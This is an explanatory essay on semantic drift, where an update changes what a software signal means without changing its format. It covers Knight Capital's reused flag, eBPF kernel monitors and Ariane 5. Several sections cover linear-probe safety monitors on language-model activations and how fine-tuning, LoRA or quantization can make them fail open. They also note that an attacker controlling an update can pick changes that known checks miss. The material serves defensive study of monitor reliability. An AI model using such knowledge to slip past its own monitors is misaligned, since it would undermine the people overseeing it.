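# Internal signals that change meaning after an update, and the monitors that depend on them

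## What an internal signal is, and how its meaning can change

An internal signal is a value inside a computer system that one component (the producer) sets and one or more others (the consumers) read and act on. It may be a status flag, a field in a data record, a number that a neural network computes on the way to its answer, or a line of reasoning that a language model writes before it replies. An update is any change to the producing system, such as new code, further training, or a new release.

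The meaning of a value is the condition its consumer takes it to indicate. The system works as long as the producer's rule for setting the value matches that condition. An update can change the rule while the signal keeps its name and format, and the consumer then keeps acting as if the values indicated the original condition. This is called semantic drift, and it often leads to a silent failure, one that triggers no error, crash or alert.

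The view that a signal's meaning lies with its consumer follows an old idea in software design. In 1971 the computer scientist David Parnas warned that two parts of a system are connected by more than shared data and passed parameters. The blogger acolyer (2016), in *Information distribution aspects of design methodology*, summarizes Parnas's view that the connections are the assumptions the parts make about each other. An update can break one of these assumptions even when the shared data is still valid.

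### A flag named idle

Take an invented case. A scheduler, the program that starts jobs on a shared machine, keeps a flag named `idle` and sets it by this rule:

idle = (no job is running) and (the queue is empty)

A second program, a watchdog, reads the flag once a minute and shuts the machine down when the flag is true, to save electricity. Later a developer adds a display that shows whether the processor is free. Waiting jobs do not matter for that purpose, so the developer shortens the rule:

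idle = (no job is running)

| State of the machine | idle before | idle after | Watchdog after the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job running, queue empty | false | false | leaves the machine on, correctly |
| Job running, jobs waiting | false | false | leaves the machine on, correctly |
| No job running, queue empty | true | true | shuts the machine down, correctly |
| No job running, jobs waiting | false | true | shuts the machine down and loses the waiting jobs |

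The two rules give different results in only one state, the gap of perhaps a second between one job and the next. A developer who tests the new version with one job sees nothing wrong. Eventually the watchdog reads the flag during that gap and shuts the machine down. The log records an orderly shutdown of an idle machine, but the waiting jobs are lost because the scheduler keeps its queue in memory.

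How much harm the change does depends on its direction. If the developer had instead added a condition, such as nobody being logged in, the watchdog would sometimes have left the machine on for no reason, wasting electricity but losing nothing. The data-engineering newsletter andrewrjones describes the same pattern in company data. When the data's meaning changes but its structure doesn't, the pipelines often keep running and the reports keep appearing, but with completely different results. Knight Capital, an American trading firm, made a costly mistake of this kind when it reused an old flag.

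### Where semantic drift ends and other failures begin

Writers in other fields use the term more loosely. *The Past Still Matters* (2025) uses it in nearly the sense above, for attributes whose meanings shift between versions of a dataset. *Monitoring Term Drift Based on Semantic Consistency in an Evolving Vector Field* (2015) uses it for the gradual change of concepts as a field of knowledge evolves, which can happen without an update. The narrower sense is useful because it separates this failure from several others that look similar but need different remedies.

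A change of format alters a signal's name, type or layout. If the developer renames `idle` to `is_idle`, the watchdog tries to read a flag that no longer exists and probably stops with an error. *A Semantic Schema for Data Quality Management in a Multi-Tenant Data Platform* (2019) distinguishes a change of format from a change of meaning in its list of the ways a schema, the declared structure of a dataset, can evolve. A team can modify a property's definition, or rename the property without altering its definition. Either change breaks the programs that read the property. Of the change requests that the platform's engineers merged between April 2015 and March 2017, 64% changed the schema in some way other than adding to it.

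As a rule of thumb, format changes cause obvious errors, but there are exceptions. *O-Funnel* (2026) describes parsers that break when a source renames a key, where the usual failure is an empty value that somebody discovers much later. *Changing Data Sources in the Age of Machine Learning for Official Statistics* (2023) treats an error message as the fortunate outcome when integers become floats or a column disappears. A better way to distinguish a format change from semantic drift is to ask whether a check of structure alone could catch it. Suppose a temperature field switches from Celsius to Fahrenheit. If the field holds a bare number, 90 is valid both before and after the switch, so no structural check can catch the change, and it is semantic drift. If every reading carries a unit label, the label changes too and the consumer can test for it, so the switch is a format change. Sculley,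 Holt and colleagues, in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, list bare numbers among the warning signs of a badly built system, because a raw float doesn't record whether it is, for example, a decision threshold.

A new default value may or may not cause drift, depending on whether the signal could already take that value. Suppose the scheduler also publishes the length of its queue and leaves the field blank when it cannot count the jobs. If an update makes it write 0 instead, the signal has drifted, because 0 already meant an empty queue and now also means that the jobs could not be counted. If the developer had chosen −1, a simple range check would have caught the change, because −1 is outside the old range. *deequ data quality validation for machine learning pipelines* advises care with such fill-in values because they can change a model's predictions unexpectedly.

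Inputs can also change while the system stays fixed. If a new customer submits thousands of short jobs, `idle` switches on and off more often, but it is true under the same condition as before. Machine-learning researchers call this distribution shift. An engineer can distinguish it from drift by feeding the same inputs to the old and new versions. If the signal's values differ, the update is responsible. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) holds the prompts fixed and replaces the model, whereas some earlier studies changed the inputs.

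The comparison is harder when nobody can rerun the old version. *Dirty Data in the Newsroom* (2025) reports a journalist's example: the occupation "computer analysts" appears in American labour statistics for 1990 but does not mean the same thing there as it does in 2020. Officials may have redefined the category, which would be drift through an update, or the work of computer analysts may have changed under the same rules, which would be a change in the inputs. Readers cannot tell which happened from the label alone, and another journalist in the study said that changes of method were usually not documented.

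A bug in the consumer exists before any update. If the watchdog's author had thought `idle` meant "nobody is logged in", the machine would have shut down at the wrong times from the first day. A consumer that was right only by luck is harder to classify. Hash tables, a common way of storing collections, return their items in an order that programmers know not to rely on. Some programs rely on it anyway, perhaps by treating the first item as the oldest, and break when a new version of the language changes the order. According to the documentation, the fault is the consumer's. Engineers at Google still expect such dependence, which they call Hyrum's Law: given enough users, somebody will depend on every observable behaviour of a system, regardless of what its contract guarantees.

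Sculley and colleagues describe a case in which improving a signal harms a model that uses it. The model has learned to compensate for a consistent error in the signal, so its predictions get worse when the signal's owners correct the error without notice. Both this case and the hash table count as semantic drift if a value's meaning is what the consumer takes it to indicate.

Deliberate tampering can affect a consumer in the same way as an honest update. But a tamperer can choose a change that the known checks miss, so Shire and Kim treat an attacker who controls the update separately from ordinary releases. A single change can also be both tampering and ordinary drift. If the developer had shortened the rule for `idle` to make the machine look underused to managers, the change would have been tampering for the managers but ordinary drift for the watchdog, which the developer never thought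 about.

### Activations, probes and error rates

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, arranged in layers. Text enters in short pieces called tokens, and each layer does arithmetic on the output of the layer before. For each token, a layer computes a vector (a list of numbers) called an activation. Weights stay fixed between updates, while activations vary with the input. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) studied models whose activations each held between 3,584 and 5,120 numbers.

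A linear probe is a small classifier that reads activations. To build one that detects harmful requests, a developer collects prompts with the labels "harmful" and "harmless", records the model's activation for each at a chosen layer, and fits one probe weight to every position in the vector. The probe's score for a new prompt with activation x is

s = w · x + b

which means: multiply each number in the activation by its probe weight, add up the products, and add a constant b. The higher the score, the more the activation resembles those of the harmful examples. The probe is a consumer of the activation, and its score is in turn a signal for whatever raises the alarm. A frozen probe keeps its w and b after the model changes.

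The threshold is the score at or above which the monitor raises an alarm. Suppose a monitor checks 1,000 harmless prompts and 100 harmful ones, and flags 10 of the harmless prompts and 80 of the harmful ones. Its false-positive rate, the share of harmless prompts it flags, is 1%. Its true-positive rate, the share of harmful prompts it flags, is 80%. These two rates together are called the operating point. Lowering the threshold can raise either rate but never reduce it. A monitor has failed open, or become more permissive, if an update leaves it flagging far fewer harmless prompts than its owner intended. It has failed closed if the update leaves it flagging far more. Shire and Kim set the cutoffs at half and double the earlier false-positive rate.

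AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random harmful prompt scores above a random harmless one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking. If three harmless prompts score 1, 2 and 3 and two harmful prompts score 2.5 and 4, the harmful prompt scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is about 0.83. If all five scores then rise by 10, a threshold of 3.5, which used to flag one prompt, flags all of them. The AUROC is still 0.83 because it depends only on how the prompts are ranked, not on a threshold.

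### The usual updates to a language model

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a further set of examples and so changes its weights. In one variety, distillation, the examples are texts that a stronger model wrote. Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight, which is expensive for large models. *LoRA* (2021) introduced a cheaper method, low-rank adaptation, that leaves the original weights alone and trains small matrices beside them. Where a layer's weight matrix W used to turn an input x into Wx, the adapted layer computes

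y = Wx + BAx

If W has k rows and d columns, B has k rows and r columns and A has r rows and d columns, with r much smaller than k or d. For k = d = 4,096 and r = 16, W holds about 16.8 million numbers, and A and B together hold about 131,000, less than 1% as many. As described in *BaLoRA* (2026), a later variant, training usually begins with B at zero, so the additions have no effect at first, and an operator can merge them into the original matrix afterwards as W + BA.

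Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits so that the model takes less memory. Four bits can distinguish only 16 values, compared with 65,536 for sixteen bits, so quantization rounds each weight to a nearby value that the smaller format can represent. QLoRA trains LoRA matrices on top of a quantized model. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) tests frozen probes under quantization, LoRA (with the added matrices kept separate and with them merged) and QLoRA. In each case the updated model keeps its architecture, so the activation at layer 12, for example, is still a vector of the same length. A frozen probe will therefore keep producing scores, whether or not they still indicate anything.

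### Assigned meaning and inferred meaning

A programmer defines `idle` in a line of code, and anyone who compares that line before and after the update can see what changed. An activation has no such definition, because training produces the weights and nobody writes down what the two-thousandth number at layer 12 stands for. An observer has to choose a property to look for, then search for a pattern in the activations that separates examples labelled for that property. Belinkov's review, *Probing Classifiers* (2021), describes choosing the property as inherent to the method. The statement "a high score means a harmful request" summarizes how the labelled examples scored.

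The summary can be partly wrong from the start. Tsatsos's probes flagged 29% to 42% of a set of prompts that sound harmful but are benign, so they were partly responding to the appearance of harm. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses a similar result from the philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann, who found that probes for true statements did poorly on negated statements. They concluded that the probes had probably learned another feature that correlated with truth in the training sets. The paper still defends probes, arguing that not all correlations are spurious.

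An accurate probe also does not show that the model uses the property. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out, an activation can hold leftover information that later layers never use. If a probe reads such information, an update might scramble it without visibly affecting the model's answers, and ordinary tests of those answers would not detect the change.

Drift is therefore harder to determine exactly in a model than in a scheduler. For `idle`, one can write out both rules and list the states in which they disagree. A probe's score indicates harm only at certain rates, and an update can change those rates by any amount. Finding out how much they changed requires new measurements on the updated model. Duan calls the expectation that the model's representation will stay stable an implicit contract. The people who fine-tune the model may not know that a probe depends on it,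 in which case the probe is what Sculley and colleagues call an undeclared consumer.

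## Software cases: a reused trading flag and kernel fields read by monitoring tools

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

In 2011 and 2012 Knight Capital accounted for about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. One of its main systems was SMARS, a router that split each customer's order (the parent order) into smaller child orders and sent them to exchanges and other trading venues. The most detailed public account of what went wrong is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order in which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, settled its case against the firm.

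SMARS ran on eight servers and had once used a function named Power Peg, which a flag switched on. As Power Peg sent out child orders, a counter added up the shares already traded and stopped the function once the parent order was full. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on the servers, where it could still run. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the SMARS code so that another application could use it. After the move, Power Peg would no longer stop when the parent order was full. Knight did not retest Power Peg, and the fault did no harm for seven years because the firm no longer used the function.

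In the summer of 2012 the New York Stock Exchange was about to start its Retail Liquidity Program, which would offer small investors better prices. Knight wrote new SMARS code for the program and reused the old flag to switch that code on. It intended to delete Power Peg in the same update, so that a "yes" would have only the new meaning. From 27 July its staff installed the code on a few servers at a time, but one technician did not copy it to the eighth server. Nobody noticed the omission, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a second technician to check the installation.

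| Time | What "yes" started on seven servers | What "yes" started on the eighth |
|---|---|---|
| Before 27 July | Power Peg | Power Peg |
| Market opening, 1 August | The new retail code | Power Peg |
| After Knight removed the new code | Power Peg | Power Peg |

The program began on 1 August. Seven servers handled its orders correctly, but on the eighth the flag started Power Peg, which sent child orders in rapid sequence regardless of how many shares it had already traded. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the parent orders were filled, but it did not pass this information to SMARS.

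While trying to stop the flood, Knight's engineers removed the new code from the seven servers that had it. Orders were still arriving with the flag set to "yes", so those servers started Power Peg as well.

In about 45 minutes, Knight traded more than 397 million shares in 154 stocks while trying to fill 212 customer orders. It was left with about $3.5 billion of unwanted purchases in some stocks and about $3.15 billion of unwanted sales in others, and it lost more than $460 million on these positions. The SEC (2013) wrote in its press release on the settlement that the router had sent more than 4 million orders. The SEC's settlement order gives that number for executions (completed trades) and puts the number of orders only at "millions".

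Between 8:01 that morning and the market's opening, an internal system sent 97 automatic e-mails to a group of Knight staff. The e-mails were about other orders for the new program, which were due to trade before the opening. They mentioned SMARS and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled". The new program started that day, but the error named a function Knight had abandoned nine years earlier, which was a fairly direct clue that something still read the flag in its old sense. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, however, and staff generally did not read them.

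After the opening, senior staff saw a very large position building in an account with a limit of $2 million. The monitoring screen did not display the limit, raise an alarm or stop the orders. The account also collected positions from several sources, so nobody could quickly tell where a position came from.

Unlike the developer who shortened the rule for `idle`, Knight's developers knew which component read the flag and planned to update that component, but they missed one copy. The flag was valid throughout, so checking an order's format could not have revealed the difference between the servers.

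The flag's changed meaning explains only part of the loss. With a working counter, Power Peg would presumably have filled each of the 212 orders once, by the wrong method, and then stopped. The blog post *SEC order explains Knight Capital systems failure* (October 2013) calls the missing test in 2005 the biggest of Knight's failures and the uncopied code perhaps the least serious.

### Whether the regulator's order explains the accident

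In Kitchen Soap's *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident*, the engineer John Allspaw argues that nobody should use the regulator's order to explain the accident or to prevent another. A regulator compares what a firm did with what the rules require, so its findings are mostly about things Knight's staff did not do. These cannot explain why the staff's actions made sense to them at the time. Allspaw also objects to standards such as "reasonably designed" controls, because people tend to judge a design by its outcome, and judged that way Knight's controls were adequate until the day before the accident.

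He lists questions that an engineering review would have asked. What made the technician confident that all eight servers had the new code? Had e-mails like the 97 arrived before, and did anyone trust them? What made removing the new code seem like a fix? He points out that engineers ordinarily try going back to the last version that worked.

Allspaw is less convincing when he complains that the order gives no motive for moving the counter, because a later paragraph mentions the other application. His objection also applies more to the SEC's list of missed opportunities than to its sequence of events, which is specific and which he does not dispute. (Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings when it agreed to pay a $12 million penalty.) The order should be good enough evidence for how the flag came to have two meanings at once, but it doesn't explain why Knight reused an old flag instead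 of adding a new one.

### Monitoring tools that read the Linux kernel

Knight owned both the flag and the servers that read it, but a probe often reads a model that other people update. The closest parallel to such a probe in ordinary software is probably eBPF, which runs small extra programs inside the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system.

An eBPF program attached to a hook, such as a kernel function, runs each time the kernel reaches that hook. It can read the function's arguments and the kernel's data structures. Engineers use such programs to measure performance, and security tools such as Falco and Tracee use them to detect malicious activity. The kernel has tens of thousands of internal functions and thousands of data structures, and its developers do not promise to keep them the same between versions.

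Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Unstable Foundations of eBPF-Based Kernel Extensions*, measured how much this matters in practice. Their tool, DepSurf, lists everything in a kernel build that an eBPF program could depend on, including functions and their arguments, data structures and their fields, and tracepoints, which are markers that kernel developers place in the code to record events. DepSurf compares these lists across builds. It then extracts the items that an eBPF program uses and checks whether any are missing or different.

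The study covered 25 builds from the Linux distribution Ubuntu, spanning 17 kernel versions, eight years and five processor architectures. The researchers checked 53 real programs against 21 of the builds and found at least one mismatch for 83% of the programs.

That 83% includes mismatches that stop a program with an error before it runs, as well as those that let it run and return bad data.

| Change in the kernel | Effect on the eBPF program | Is there an error? |
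|---|---|---|
| A function, field or tracepoint is missing | It cannot compile, load or attach | Yes, before it runs |
| The compiler merges a function into all of its callers | It cannot attach | Yes, before it runs |
| A function's arguments change | It reads the wrong data | Usually not |
| A field's type changes to a compatible one | It misinterprets the data | Usually not |
| The compiler merges a function into only some of its callers | It misses some of the calls | No |

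Silent mismatches are common. Up to 6% of kernel functions changed their arguments or return type between one long-term release and the next, about two years apart, and the compiler merged up to 11% of functions into only some of their callers. Of the study's 53 programs, 17 depend on at least one function with a mismatch of either kind. Not all 17 necessarily return wrong results. For example, vfsstat only counts calls, so a changed argument would not affect it, but it would undercount calls to a function that the compiler had merged into only some of its callers.

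One of the kernel changes fits the definition of semantic drift almost exactly. Developers changed the unit of the time argument to `account_idle_time` from jiffies, the ticks of the kernel's clock, to nanoseconds. On a kernel that ticks 250 times a second, one jiffy is 4 million nanoseconds, so a monitor that still assumed jiffies would overstate the idle time by a factor of 4 million. The monitor reads the argument from the processor as an untyped number, so no error occurs.

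A similar change to one tracepoint was easier to notice. When the developers switched a field from microseconds to nanoseconds, they renamed it from `value_usec` to `value_nsec`. A program that looks up the old name finds no such field and stops with an error.

A signal's meaning can change even when nobody has edited the function being monitored. In an example from Zhong and colleagues, the compiler copies the body of `vfs_fsync` into a caller in the same source file but cannot do so for a caller in another file. A monitor attached to `vfs_fsync` then records calls from the other file but misses those from the same file. Its log looks complete, but the absence of a recorded call no longer means that no call took place. A different compiler version or setting may change which calls are missing.

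Some security tools use eBPF programs that attach to the kernel's security hooks, where their return value decides whether an operation may go ahead. These hooks are not stable either, so a program could read the wrong argument and allow an operation it should deny.

An explicit error does not guarantee a quick repair. The program biotop, which measures delays in disk reads and writes, could no longer attach to the kernel after a developer reorganized two kernel functions. Anyone who started it on the new kernel got an error message saying so. About a year passed before a user of Fedora, another Linux distribution, reported the problem, and the whole repair took two years. The fix worked only on newer kernels.

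Up to 5% of tracepoints disappeared and up to 16% changed between long-term releases, although tracepoints were supposed to be the safer choice and many developers assume that they are stable. In one case, the developers removed the tracepoint `kmem_alloc` and renamed `kmem_alloc_node` to `kmem_alloc`, although they expected this to break some tools. This resembles Knight's decision to reuse a flag, except that the people reading the signal worked elsewhere. Some kernel developers hesitate to add tracepoints at all, because a tracepoint is difficult to change once outsiders depend on it.

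### Ariane 5, a borderline case

The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its flight on 4 June 1996. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996) reports the inquiry board's findings. The rocket had two identical units for measuring its orientation and movement, one active and one on standby. Each ran software that converted a value related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. The value had stayed within range on flights of the older Ariane 4, which used practically the same unit. Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity five times as fast, so the value went out of range and the conversion failed, first in the standby unit and about 0.05 seconds later in the active one.

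The specification required a unit with such an error to report the failure on the data line and shut down its processor. The active unit sent the main computer a diagnostic bit pattern instead of flight data. The computer processed the pattern as a measurement and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred. The rocket turned sharply and the force of the air tore it apart.

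This resembles semantic drift in that the data line stopped carrying measurements and began carrying something else in a form the computer could still read. But no update had changed the unit's rule for what to send, and the specification already provided for a failure report. Given the same flight, the old and new units would have produced practically the same output. The flight itself had changed, which exposed a failure value that the main computer did not handle. The case would be closer to drift, with the change on the consumer's side, if Ariane 4's computer would have recognized the pattern, but Lions does not settle whether it would have.

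The misreading also matters less here than in the Knight case. The main computer was designed to switch to the standby unit if the active one failed, but by then both had failed. Recognizing the pattern might have changed how the rocket was lost, but the board concluded that the loss of the mission was inevitable from that point on.

The value that caused the error had stopped being meaningful a little earlier. It belonged to software that aligned the unit before launch and assumed that the rocket was standing still. After lift-off, the software treated the rocket's movement as errors in its own sensors. This happened on every flight where the software kept running, so an update did not cause the change in meaning here either, but it shows that a value can lose its meaning within a single run.

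### What could have shown the mismatch

| Case | Who changed the meaning | Who read the signal | What could have shown the mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight's flag | Knight's developers, who reused it for the retail program | The eighth server, and later all eight | A comparison of the code on the eight servers, or the 97 e-mails |
| Kernel internals | Kernel developers, or the compiler when it merged functions | eBPF tools, often from other developers | A comparison of each new kernel with what the tools depend on |
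| Ariane 5's data line | Nobody, through an update; a failed unit sent a diagnostic pattern | The main computer | A ground test of the real unit with Ariane 5's planned flight |

For Knight, the SEC also names a control that would have compared the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it. This comparison would have shown millions of orders going out for 212 coming in, however the server interpreted the flag. *SEC order explains Knight Capital systems failure* argues that SMARS did not need its own checks, because a routine called only by other code does not normally repeat that code's checks, just as a program does not ask for a customer's password at every step. This is a fair point about checks on incoming orders, which the 212 orders would have passed anyway, but it does not apply to comparing input with output.

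Ariane's engineers had planned to include the real measuring units in their simulations of the whole flight, but in 1992 they decided to use software models instead, partly because they regarded the real units as already qualified. The board accepted their technical reasons but still thought the decision risky. It found that a ground test with simulated acceleration signals and a turntable would have exposed the fault.

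DepSurf could have warned biotop's developers before the new kernel came out, but it compares declarations and, as Zhong and colleagues acknowledge, does not analyze their meaning. It can report the change to `account_idle_time` because the kernel developers changed the argument's type along with its unit. If they had changed only the unit, the old and new declarations would have matched. Somebody would then have had to find the error by leaving a machine idle for a known time and comparing that time with the monitor's reading.

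## Why a change of meaning raises no error, and which engineering practices catch it

Knight's reused flag and the kernel's idle-time argument both went on carrying valid values after their meanings had changed. The reasons why such changes stay silent are general enough to set out as an argument with four premises:

1. Automatic checks test a signal's format, not its meaning.
2. Producers do not know all their consumers, so they cannot warn them.
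3. A wrong value still looks plausible to whoever reads it.
4. A monitor's normal output is silence, so nobody notices when a broken one stays silent.

When all four premises hold, the change goes undetected by the compiler, the producer's developers, the consumer and the people who rely on the consumer. The fourth premise matters only if the consumer is a monitor; for something like the watchdog, the other three are enough. But engineers have practices that make each premise false, and the argument fails if even one of these practices works.

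### Automatic checks test format, not meaning

Software engineers call an update a breaking change if it makes a consumer's code fail. Syntactic changes alter the interface (names, arguments and types), while behavioural changes alter what the code does but leave the interface intact. Chen, Bi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 97 studies in *Breaking Changes in Software Ecosystems* and concluded that behavioural changes cause no compiler, linker or runtime error of their own. Consumers notice them only if their code checks the affected value or visibly depends on it.

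For example, in version 3.10.1 of lodash, a widely used JavaScript library, calling `_.sample()` with a count of 3 returned an array of three random items. In version 4.17.21, the function ignores the count and returns one item. *Who Broke Me?* (Chen, Bi and colleagues, 2026) describes how this change broke a chat-bot plug-in that runs polls about coffee shops. The call still ran, because JavaScript does not check the number of arguments, but the plug-in stored an empty list of venues. Six of its tests failed, and lodash did not appear in any of the error messages.

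In *Has My Release Disobeyed Semantic Versioning?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2022) measured how often a function's behavior changes while its signature (its name, arguments and return type) stays the same. Their tool, Sembid, compares the logic behind the two versions of such a function. They ran it on 546 pairs of versions from 21 leading Java libraries, covering about 1.6 million functions. In minor releases, 4.06% of functions behaved differently under an unchanged signature, while 1.04% had a broken signature. In patch releases, which should contain only bug fixes, the figures were 1.10% and 0.38%. These rates are estimates, since about 19% of the tool's reports on a benchmark were wrong.

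A more recent measurement covers only the changes that consumers run into. *Understanding the Impact of APIs Behavioral Breaking Changes on Client Applications* (Jayasuriya, Terragni and colleagues, 2024) applied 30,548 library updates to 8,086 Java projects and ran each project's own tests. The projects still compiled, but 2.30% of the updates made a test fail. The true rate is probably higher, because a project's tests rarely exercise everything it uses. Other estimates vary widely, partly because researchers count different things. *Breaking Bad?* (2021) cites a study that found behavioural incompatibilities in 76.5% of releases, but that figure presumably includes every release in which at least one function changed.

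Programmers also write automated tests, which do check values, and researchers use them to find many of these changes. *Towards Better Comprehension of Breaking Changes in the NPM Ecosystem* (2024) describes running the tests from one version of a JavaScript project on the code of the next and counting a change as breaking if tests that used to pass now fail. But a test checks only the cases its author thought of. Zhang and colleagues examined 500 functions whose underlying code had changed and which still passed their old tests. For 27.4% of them, behaviour had changed on some input that no test had tried.

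Language models can write additional tests, with limited success so far. In *BreakGuard* (2026), generated tests revealed at most 27 of 89 known breaking changes, mostly through runtime errors. The tests rarely checked behaviour. The best result came from GPT-4o, which was already old by 2026, so newer models may do better.

A stronger objection is that many behavioural changes do raise errors. Sharma and Lam, in *Detecting Exception-Related Behavioural Breaking Changes with UnCheckGuard*, found that 120 of 302 Java libraries had added exceptions (errors that interrupt a program) that do not appear in any function's signature. In one library, creating a connection with an empty host name used to work and now raises an error. Jayasuriya and colleagues report that 59.35% of the failing tests they analysed stopped with an error without reaching a comparison of values. Their sample included only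 changes that made a test fail, so this figure provides little evidence about silent changes. It does show that "behavioural" covers more than semantic drift, and that the published rates include many changes a user would notice.

If engineers change a signal's format whenever its meaning changes, automatic checks can detect the change. Protocol Buffers, Google's system for exchanging structured data between programs, has a strict form of this practice. Programs find each field in the encoded data by its number, not its name, so Protocol Buffers' *Language Guide (proto 3)* forbids reusing a number. A developer who deletes a field should mark its number as reserved, and the compiler then rejects any new field that uses it.

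If the scheduler published its status this way, the developer who wanted to show a free processor would have added a field and left `idle` alone:

```
message SchedulerStatus {
  bool idle = 4;             // no job running and queue empty
  bool processor_free = 5;   // no job running
}
```

The developers give the new meaning a new number as well as a new name. Renaming field 4 would not be enough, because an old watchdog would still read whatever arrived under that number. If they later delete `idle`, they replace its line with `reserved 4;`.

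The compiler can enforce the reservation but cannot detect a change to the rule behind field 4, so the practice depends on the producer's developers recognizing when they change a field's meaning. Deleting a field can also cause a failure without raising an error. In the current version of the format, a missing true-or-false field ordinarily reads as false, so an old watchdog would never shut the machine down again after `idle` was deleted. If the flag had been named `busy`, the same default would have caused a more harmful failure, because the watchdog would have shut the machine down in the middle of a job.

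Semantic versioning applies the same idea to whole releases. Version numbers take the form major.minor.patch. A producer raises the major number for incompatible changes to the public interface, the minor number for compatible additions and the patch number for compatible bug fixes. *Putting the Semantics into Semantic Versioning* (2020) describes the scheme as a way for a library's developers to tell users about the effects of a change. Package managers, the programs that install libraries, accept minor and patch releases automatically and hold back major ones.

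This works well when producers number their releases correctly. In *CratesBump*, Hassnain (2026) examined about 570,000 early Rust library releases whose version numbers marked them as breaking. Only 2.2% of the dependency links to those libraries would have allowed an automatic update to the new version. But in a random sample of releases, at least 14.9% of the minor ones and 8.7% of the patch ones broke the public interface, although their numbers marked them as compatible. The checking tool could not detect changes in behaviour, so the full rate of mislabelled releases must be higher. In the Java study by Jayasuriya and colleagues, 48.35% of the behavioural breaks arrived in minor updates and 18.27% in patch updates.

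Producers often don't announce such changes either. Chen and colleagues cite an earlier finding that documentation mentioned only 27.7% of the behavioural incompatibilities that researchers had detected. Some producers publish no version that a consumer could attach a warning to. *Silent Updates* (2026) uses that term for changes to deployed AI systems that affect users and that the provider does not link to a named version and date. An unannounced change to a safety classifier counts, even if the model's weights stay the same.

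### Producers do not know all their consumers

A producer could ask every consumer what they take a signal to mean, but finding them all is hard. As Hyrum's Law describes, a consumer may depend on behaviour that the producer never promised and does not think of as a signal.

Monce, Degueule and colleagues (2025), in *Client–Library Compatibility Testing with API Interaction Snapshots*, describe a change in a Java text library. One function split a string into pieces and returned an independent copy of the list. In version 1.10 a maintainer simplified the code, and the function began returning a fixed-size list that shared its storage with the library's internal data. The list held the same pieces as before, so client code that only read them was unaffected. Client code that tried to add an item got an error, and client code that reordered the list also reordered the library's own data, with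 no error.

Machine learning makes the problem worse because other teams can easily reuse a model's output without its owners' knowledge, becoming what Sculley and colleagues call undeclared consumers. Suppose a shop's model estimates how likely each customer is to return a purchase. Another team finds the scores in a log and uses them to decide who gets free delivery. When the owners retrain the model, they check its effect on returns but have no reason to check its effect on free delivery.

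User complaints can expose failures that users can see, but they are less likely to expose a change of meaning. *Breaking and Mending Compatibility* makes what is probably the best case for relying on complaints. Feathers argues that a project with users has a built-in mechanism for maintaining compatibility, because people complain when it breaks, and mostly they do so quickly. On this view, a producer doesn't need a list of consumers, since those who matter will come forward. But before people can complain about an update, they have to notice that something is wrong and trace it to that update, and they have little reason to do either when the consumer they use still receives valid values. Even the kernel change that stopped biotop with an explicit message went unreported for about a year.

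The direct remedy is a consumer registry, a list in which everyone who reads a signal enters their program, a contact and the condition they take the signal to indicate. A voluntary list will always be incomplete, because people who borrow a convenient value from a log do not think of themselves as its consumers. Access restrictions make the list more reliable. If a program must be registered to get the credential for reading the signal, every program that reads it directly will be listed. But a registered program may copy the value to a file that five unregistered programs read. The producer can use the registry to find out whom to ask about a change, but it does not test whether the signal still indicates the condition each consumer entered.

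A consumer-driven contract test goes further. The consumer's developers write down their assumption as a test, and the producer runs it before every release. For the watchdog it might be:

```
def test_idle_means_safe_to_shut_down():
    s = Scheduler(running=None, queue=["job 7"])
    assert s.idle == False
```

The test creates a scheduler with no job running and one job waiting, then checks that `idle` is false. The two rules give different results only in this state, so the test passes under the original rule and fails under the shortened one while the developer is still working on the change. The developer can see from the test's name who depends on the flag and why.

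A contract test covers only the states its author includes. If the watchdog's author had tested only an empty queue and a running job, the two obvious cases, both versions of the rule would have passed. The consumer also has to write the test, and many do not. Jayasuriya and colleagues found that 43.25% of the Java projects they considered had no tests.

Monce and colleagues try to avoid this problem by extracting the contract automatically. Their tool, GILESI, runs a consumer's existing tests and records the function, inputs and returned value of each call between the consumer and the library. After an update, it repeats the run and reports any difference between the recordings, even if no test fails. To evaluate it, the researchers replaced the contents of library functions, one at a time, with a line that returned a default value such as zero. GILESI detected 96% of 158 such changes, while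 the consumers' tests detected 89%. The seven changes GILESI missed altered side effects, such as writing to a file, that don't affect the returned value. Replacing a function's entire contents is a drastic change, and the difference between the two detection rates might be wider or narrower for subtle ones. GILESI also records only the calls that occur during the tests, so a watchdog without tests would yield no contract.

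Producers can at least document what each field means for consumers they can't identify. Protocol Buffers' *API Best Practices* recommends this because other people will inherit the definitions without knowing what their author had in mind. Later developers can compare their changes with the documented meaning, and unknown consumers may discover a misunderstanding before it causes a problem.

### Wrong values still look plausible

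When a signal changes meaning but not format, its values usually stay within their old range. Each value could have been correct, so a consumer who was not warned of the change is unlikely to notice it. A review by Chen and colleagues cites a study that found 93 changes to default settings in three Python libraries for data analysis, 77 of them in the machine-learning library scikit-learn. One changed how a classifier chose an internal parameter if the user did not set it. In one example, accuracy rose from 0.05 to 0.82 with no change to the user's code. Every prediction was one of the permitted categories both before and after the update, so only somebody who knew the right answers could have told the two versions apart.

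Some changes of meaning are easier to detect. A crude upper limit would have caught the kernel's switch from clock ticks to nanoseconds. Even when individual values look normal, their average may not. An operator who charts how often a flag is true can set an alert for a sudden shift without knowing what the flag means.

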